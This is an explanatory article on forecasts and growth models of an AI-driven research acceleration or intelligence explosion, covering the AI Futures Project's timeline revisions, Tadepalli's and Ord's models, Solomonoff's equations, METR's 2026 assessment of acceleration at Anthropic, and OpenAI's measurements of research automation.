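The forecast's delay in 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the version behind *AI 2027* had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of these five years came from giving less weight to the help that AI provides before it can do all the coding. The old model had in effect assumed that software improvements never become harder to find, and it contained a bug that exaggerated AI's early contribution. Accounting for the company's need for chips to run experiments added another year. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked with the group and expected slower progress, notes that the group's forecasts moved gradually towards its own during 2025 and then quickly back in early 2026.

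The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. From that month on, the group's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a new law could delay a milestone without proving the forecasts wrong.

### The November 2026 update

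On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The main reason was a METR report that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

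Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more help from AI than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. If doubling research labour speeds up progress by only 19% (an α of 0.25, within Kwa's range), labour has to grow about eightfold to make progress 1.7 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, a company whose AI increases its research labour that much is already close to SAR.

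Lifland and colleagues compared several methods of extrapolating from there.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
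| Keep only the full model's runs that have a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes further acceleration from automation and AI in most of the selected runs already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That level of research taste is consistent with preliminary results from a P-Zero Research evaluation, cited in the August update, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The date moves later when the selected runs must also match an estimate of 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

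Runs selected in this way may be a poor guide to later progress. The model gave what actually happened less than a 4% chance, so the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. The result also depends heavily on one estimate at one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI's share would be too small to justify such a large revision. The straight-line methods better support a date around the end of 2027, although they use much of the same evidence.

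The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when the companies were reporting faster progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR's report covers the automation of AI research and contains no evidence about whether an excellent AI researcher could quickly build a system that matches top experts in every other field. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often argue that this step requires data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. The AI Futures Model treats the step as one more research milestone, so any sign of faster AI research also moves the model's TED-AI date earlier.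 Tadepalli adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration may come from having more computing power for experiments. If so, the feedback loop from AI's own work is weaker than the 1.7-fold figure implies.

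## Tadepalli's and Ord's 2026 models of what an explosion requires

Forethought's condition for an explosion, that r exceed 1, applies only after AI has taken over all AI research. In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli drops that premise and asks whether AI is taking over research tasks fast enough for an explosion, which people can try to measure today. In August 2026, Ord examined the equations behind such models and concluded that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than they suggest. Both papers describe an explosion by how the pace of progress changes, so neither requires AI to reach a human-level threshold before an explosion starts.

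### Capability and efficiency

Most growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, so in them enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. It also implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI can replace a much better one.

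To avoid this, Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and separates two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes a similar distinction for research in any field, and treats the strength of bottlenecks as a third factor.

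Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed, and assumes that a company assigns people and AI to tasks to maximize research output. Tadepalli combines the tasks using Davidson's formula for partial automation, with ρ at about −0.64 instead of −0.5. The table shows results for companies whose chips can run different numbers of AI workers, where each AI worker equals one person on the tasks AI can do. Research output is 1 when people work without AI.

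| Share of tasks AI can do | 1 AI worker per person | 10 per person | 100 per person | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 370 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 134,000 |

The top row shows the effect of improving efficiency alone. Even unlimited AI labour raises output less than sixfold, because the half of the tasks left to people limits total output. The first column shows the effect of improving capability alone. As AI learns more tasks, the company has to spread the same AI labour over all of them, and output never exceeds the total number of workers, human and AI.

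Both kinds of progress depend on the level of AI technology, A. Tadepalli assumes that a 1% rise in A increases efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. As in Forethought's equation, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. In the long run, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

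efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

Here σ measures how well work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If efficiency rises in proportion to A, η is 1 and the first ratio is Forethought's r. The second ratio describes the ceiling in the last column of the table. That ceiling has to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles.

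In this model, the human share of tasks shrinks by a constant percentage, so it never reaches zero and AI never takes over every task. An explosion is still possible because the ceiling rises without limit as the human share shrinks. The two conditions only describe where progress eventually leads, so a company could meet both while AI still did few of its tasks, and might then wait a long time for the acceleration.

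### Calibrating the two conditions

A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. But Tadepalli can calculate both ratios from observable growth rates during a period of steady growth.

The returns for efficiency are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies. The combined estimate for efficiency is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in natural logarithms. Research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 0.86. The returns are therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

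Other defensible inputs would put the result clearly above or below 1. If computing for experiments counts as research effort, the denominator rises to 1.15 and the returns fall to 0.8. Using the growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which is only about 23% a year, would raise the returns to about 4.4. Tadepalli also assumes that AI did little of the research during this period. If it did a good deal, research effort grew faster than headcount, and the true returns are lower.

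Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The share of work left to people is then the share of working hours spent on the longer tasks.

Tadepalli estimates how fast this share falls by fitting a Pareto distribution to the lengths of METR's tasks. In this distribution, the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). The fitted k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work and leaves 2^(−1.31), or 40%.

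METR found that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. With a fixed stock of chips, only the part due to software would continue, which Whitfill and colleagues put at 46%. The human share therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 a year, losing about two-thirds of its size each year. Dividing by the growth of research staff and by 1 − σ gives

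capability returns = 1.16 ÷ (0.86 × 0.39) ≈ 3.45

The capability condition thus holds comfortably at the central values, but the efficiency condition barely holds. Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. For each input, the last column of the table shows how much of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs would disappear if researchers knew that input exactly.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed |
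|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Task-length exponent, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli does not call 49% the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are merely wide enough to cover the published estimates, which are noisy and describe past AI development. The figure also follows almost directly from the efficiency estimate, whose central value is so close to 1 that about half of the draws land on each side of 1.

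The simulation gives better evidence about which kind of progress is the constraint. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove only 24% of the uncertainty. For example, the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November would raise capability returns to about 4.1, but efficiency would still be the constraint.

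Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker who wanted to prevent an explosion could target efficiency, since lowering the central estimate of efficiency returns by about 6% would bring it down to 1. The 6% figure is much too precise to guide a regulator, because the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and a cut of that size might be unnecessary or far too small.

### How far the assumptions hold

Only 15 of the 96 tasks with measured lengths, those longer than four hours, determine k in Tadepalli's Pareto distribution, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. Including every task longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, so a doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. The data don't cover how research hours are distributed among projects that last for months. METR also designed or selected these tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match those of the work at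 an AI company.

Some error of this kind would not change the capability result. With the other inputs unchanged, k could fall to about 0.38 before capability returns dropped to 1. But two pessimistic assumptions together would reverse the result. If k is 0.52 and σ is zero, meaning that extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another, capability returns are only about 0.5.

The assumption that η, μ and β stay constant forever is harder to defend. The last tasks left to people may also be the hardest, such as choosing research directions. If so, the human share will shrink more and more slowly, and the capability condition could fail in the long run even though recent trends satisfy it. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks are likely to remain hard to automate. A constant η also rules out any limit to how efficient software can become.

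Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing that research needs for experiments and for training new models. Its chips only run AI workers. A shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, so the two conditions are better read as necessary than as sufficient.

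The problem of the first-year students also arises within each task, because Tadepalli treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing more of it. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore doesn't separately represent superhuman research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

Adding capability partly answers Ord's objection that efficiency models describe only a labour explosion, because the AI systems in Tadepalli's model learn new kinds of work. But the model's list of tasks contains only work that people can already do.

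### Growth that accelerates without reaching infinity

In Tadepalli's model, every explosion reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord calls this a singularity, and doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. Such a model could still describe part of the rise well, as an exponential curve can describe the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. But Ord shows that the infinite result depends on a particular form of equation, which most recent models share:

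rate of change of A = k × A^r

Here k is a constant. Growth is exponential when r is 1 and slower than exponential when r is below 1. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time.

With a fixed stock of chips, Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Forethought's r is λ ÷ β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but they can differ a good deal in size. Davidson and Houlden's central values, 1.2 for Forethought's r and 0.3 for λ, imply a β of 0.25 and an Ord's r of only 1.05. The averages that Chan and colleagues use give about 1.39 for both, because their β is close to 1.

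Other equations allow growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity. Ord's main example is

rate of change of A = A × log A

Under this equation, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, 10,000, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ at equal intervals. The growth rate keeps rising, but A is always finite. AI research might follow this pattern if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, for instance because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this equation for the same reason and thought long-run data already showed this pattern.

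Ord concedes that only a narrow range of equations behaves this way. Growth could easily fall outside that range if ideas become harder to find or researchers duplicate work. A stronger reason to doubt a singularity is that each round of improvement takes time, a delay that the oldest mathematical model of this kind also left out.

### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a community of computer scientists that buys machines to join its work. Let c be the size of the community, counting machines, and x the computing power a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start. The equations are

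dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

R is the rate of spending on machines. An R of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting prices, buys machines equal to the whole human community. The constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years when only people do the research. As machines join the research, prices fall faster, and the same budget buys more machines.

For any positive rate of spending R, c becomes infinite in finite time. This takes 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much adds only about 17 years. Solomonoff counted these years from the point when $100 million would buy 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, which he expected around 2025. Together, these machines would match the whole computer science community, a much higher threshold than a single machine that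 matches a person.

At $10 million a year in spending, R is 0.1 and the infinity comes about 11 years later. Solomonoff read this as growth of at least a hundredfold in that time, and warned that infinities usually mean equations are no longer valid. The critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits.

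In these equations, any improvement in chips helps the researchers immediately. In practice, engineers have to design, manufacture and install a chip before anyone can use it to design the next one.

### The time around the feedback loop

Ord defines the generation time as the time one round of the feedback loop takes. It may be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better method of pretraining, and seconds when an AI rewrites the software tools it works with. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds can fit before any given date and each round adds a finite amount.

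A singularity therefore requires that generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and that the gains from those rounds add up without limit. Ord's examples show that the first requirement matters much more. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about a century, and there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

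Ord expects accelerating growth without a singularity to be the normal case, because generation times are unlikely to shrink to zero. In Yudkowsky's 1996 model, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, a minimum of one month per doubling would prevent a singularity but still leave growth of about 4,000-fold a year. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

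How short the loop can become is uncertain. Ord expects training times to reach a limit, whereas Forethought argues that training runs could keep getting shorter. Ord also thinks that loops lasting only seconds would soon run out of improvements if the model itself did not change.

If the loop has a minimum length, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, while people do the research. It accelerates as AI shortens the loop, then becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, once the loop can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off at some ceiling, which could be the limit of intelligence itself or a limit set by the available chips, the training data or a weakness of neural networks.

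The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also be limited. The economist Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard models lack a parameter for how well researchers can work in parallel. Millions of AI researchers help only to the extent that someone can divide a problem among them, coordinate the work and combine the results. Forethought's λ allows for duplicated effort but sets no maximum on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Even with a λ of 0.3, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress 63 times as fast. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an explosion would involve.

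### What measurements can and cannot settle

Ord's conditions for a singularity depend on the whole future course of progress, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude one. Suppose that AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would always remain finite, even though the early growth looks like the start of a singularity. Ord regards measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but measurements of AI progress are rough, and outcomes differ enormously on either side of that boundary. Both problems apply to Tadepalli's efficiency estimate of 1.07.

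A measure can also become infinite without that meaning much. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. When a machine stops failing, that average becomes infinite, although the machine's reliability has only risen from nearly 100% to exactly 100%. A time horizon could likewise become infinite because an AI had mastered the kinds of task in METR's tests. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, and another system might be far better at the same tasks.

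Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times for the feedback loop, especially for pretraining and later reinforcement learning. Tadepalli prioritizes better data on how quickly leading AI systems become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, and on how much research effort each gain takes.

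## Measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Ord and Tadepalli both wanted better data from the leading companies. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some, and METR examined Anthropic's internal records. These data concern how much AI already speeds up AI research while people still do much of the work, a figure that was a guess in earlier models.

### METR's access to Anthropic

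METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

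The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

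Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend themselves, but they mostly have to trust METR about the causes of the acceleration.

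Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results can be graded. It is uncertain how far it extends to open-ended work.

### The index behind the estimate

The public part of the evidence uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. A statistical model estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so researchers can compare systems that were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's own version, called AECI, includes its unreleased models.

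The slope of AECI over time is meaningful, although points on the index have no meaning by themselves. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year in METR's graph, and implies a rate of about 15 points a year before the acceleration. A steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so doubling the slope roughly halves the horizon's doubling time.

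METR's main analysis found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate depends more on which models METR includes and how it assumes difficulty varies among the tasks in a benchmark.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
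| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 after the jump |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay before the slope changes | 1.69 after the delay |

Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone cannot establish a doubling. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests by contrast that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

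The last two rows of the table concern the shape of the trend. Mythos Preview scored so well that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change in slope more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in a document accompanying one of its Haiku models. But a jump and a smaller change in slope can both be real, and dprkay's versions match the points well. If both are real, progress for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times the old rate.

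Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so any later increase looks larger when measured against that period.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If research is twice as fast overall and the causes multiply, AI speeds it up by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else by a factor of about 1.15. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in November because of the same 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

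Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic removed METR's main reasons for the 80% figure. Some supporting evidence is public, however. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so colleagues left some experiments undone, but that with AI they test many more ideas.

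However, a second researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Its 80% figure therefore applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year's progress.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause for Anthropic's speed-up. Anthropic may have started benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also doubled, so each company has doubled its pace once.

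This is a serious objection, because AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that three of the four measures it examined had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but that doesn't answer the objection, since OpenAI's lasted too. Separate figures for each stage of training would be more useful, but METR did not publish them. If they showed that Anthropic was also improving its pretraining much faster than before, a late start on reasoning could not explain that improvement.

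AI was still mostly helping people do their research. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

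### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling labour

If AI made every researcher twice as productive, Anthropic's models would improve much less than twice as fast. Cotra explains this in two steps.

First, effective compute grows through both better software and larger training runs. If each usually supplies half of the progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the acceleration in software, partly because some of that acceleration may not come from AI.

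Second, software research needs computing for experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important, software progress rises with the square root of labour, and making it three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine times the labour.

The table shows the results of both steps for different levels of uplift, assuming that software accounts for half of normal progress and that computing for experiments continues on its previous trend. The last column replaces the square root with an exponent of 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's central value in Forethought's simulation.

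| Uplift in research labour | Software progress, exponent 0.5 | Total progress, exponent 0.5 | Total progress, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| 39× | 6.2× | 3.6× | 2× |

These are the immediate effects. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that after several months of accelerated progress, the uplift would need to be tenfold. Researchers would then do everything ten times as fast, from reading to running meetings, which would achieve much more than giving each of them nine extra colleagues.

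A company whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this explains much of what METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling labour alone makes software progress 1.8 times as fast. If research compute also triples, progress is three times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by METR's 80% puts AI's share of the increase at 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

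METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because a company can run more experiments without growing its main training runs faster. How much the argument reduces AI's share depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still helped cause the whole increase, but only the part due to labour would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing.

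That difference matters for predicting a software intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Davidson argues that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace by adding labour and did not run short of compute, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still appear later. But if research compute grew along with labour, as Tadepalli argues, the doubling is little evidence of how research would go if labour grew while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

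### Staff surveys and controlled experiments

Anthropic has asked its staff several times how much AI helps them, and the reported uplift has risen quickly. For Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's Shortform*. The April 2026 survey found an uplift of 4. In October, informal emoji polls on the company's Slack averaged about 12 for the most capable internal model.

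Under Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 12 would be enough to double progress. Cotra finds the agreement between the polls and the calculation surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the calculation could easily be off by a factor of two. It is also unclear whether staff were all answering the same question. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the April figure should mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour. Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, thought this very unlikely.

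Output figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026 on an internal test of making training code run faster, against about threefold for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. That task has an unusually clear measure of success, which much research lacks.

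In a trial published in July 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up, although the trial's result applies to early 2025 tools and to people who knew their code very well.

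METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools and discussed the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The study put uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, but it attracted too few of the programmers who expected AI to help them most, and some participants held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. Both kinds of selection remove the cases where AI helps most, so the estimate is probably too low, and this problem gets worse as AI improves.

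Surveys are therefore likely to overstate uplift and the experiments to understate it, and the range from 1.2 to 12 is consistent with nearly any view of the feedback loop. The surveys and experiments also measure different things, since a programmer's speed on a coding task is only part of a researcher's productivity.

In Kwa's simpler model of research automation, the tasks left to people limit the gain. If coding is half of AI research and AI takes over all of it, the effective labour force only doubles, however fast the AI writes code. A tenfold uplift requires AI to take over 90% of the work, including much that is not coding. AI can also speed up tasks it cannot do alone, such as reading papers or interpreting results, so the real limit is less strict. Even so, a report that programmers write code ten times as fast is poor evidence of a tenfold uplift in research.

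### Anthropic's threshold and METR's reviews

METR had already objected in May 2026 to Anthropic's use of survey evidence, when it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

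METR found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could considerably speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

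The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for that earlier stage. As Cotra describes it, AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress if the company observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

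Anthropic's threshold measures how fast the company's models improve, whereas full automation (ASARA), on which Forethought's model depends, is defined by what an AI can do. A company could cross Anthropic's threshold while people still chose every research direction, and two companies with the same AI could fall on different sides of it if one had more chips for experiments. The threshold's advantage for a regulator is that a company can cross it, and notice that it has, while people still play a large part in the research.

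Anthropic placed itself just below the threshold in the public version of its August risk report, saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in such judgements because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one leading indicator in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

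METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra thought the company had already met it.

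Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was slow for Anthropic. The policy compares recent progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 10% above METR's baseline, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to 1.7. The second condition is easier to meet, since it requires only that AI is a plausible cause. The evidence is close enough to the threshold that whether a company reports crossing it could depend on which baseline it chooses or which model it counts.

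### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI set thresholds for itself based on the kind of work AI can do. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also working under human supervision.

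By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than people did. These figures measure an input to research, and OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with them.

A second report with the same main title, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the results varied widely by type of work.

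| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours, March 2026 | 23% |
| Tasks of two to four hours, October 2026 | 46% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that were two to four hours long, much less than METR's time horizons would suggest. METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra completes half of METR's test tasks at a length of about a working week, which is roughly ten times longer. This gap probably exists partly because researchers do not use the best model for everything, and partly because their tasks are messier than METR's and have less complete instructions. Even so, the result is a useful correction to forecasts that assume that if an AI can complete long, self-contained tasks, it can do a researcher's job for that long.

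OpenAI's September definition of an intern allows human direction, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. An agent can meet the definition by completing a three-day task with several corrections and still fail most shorter tasks when left alone.

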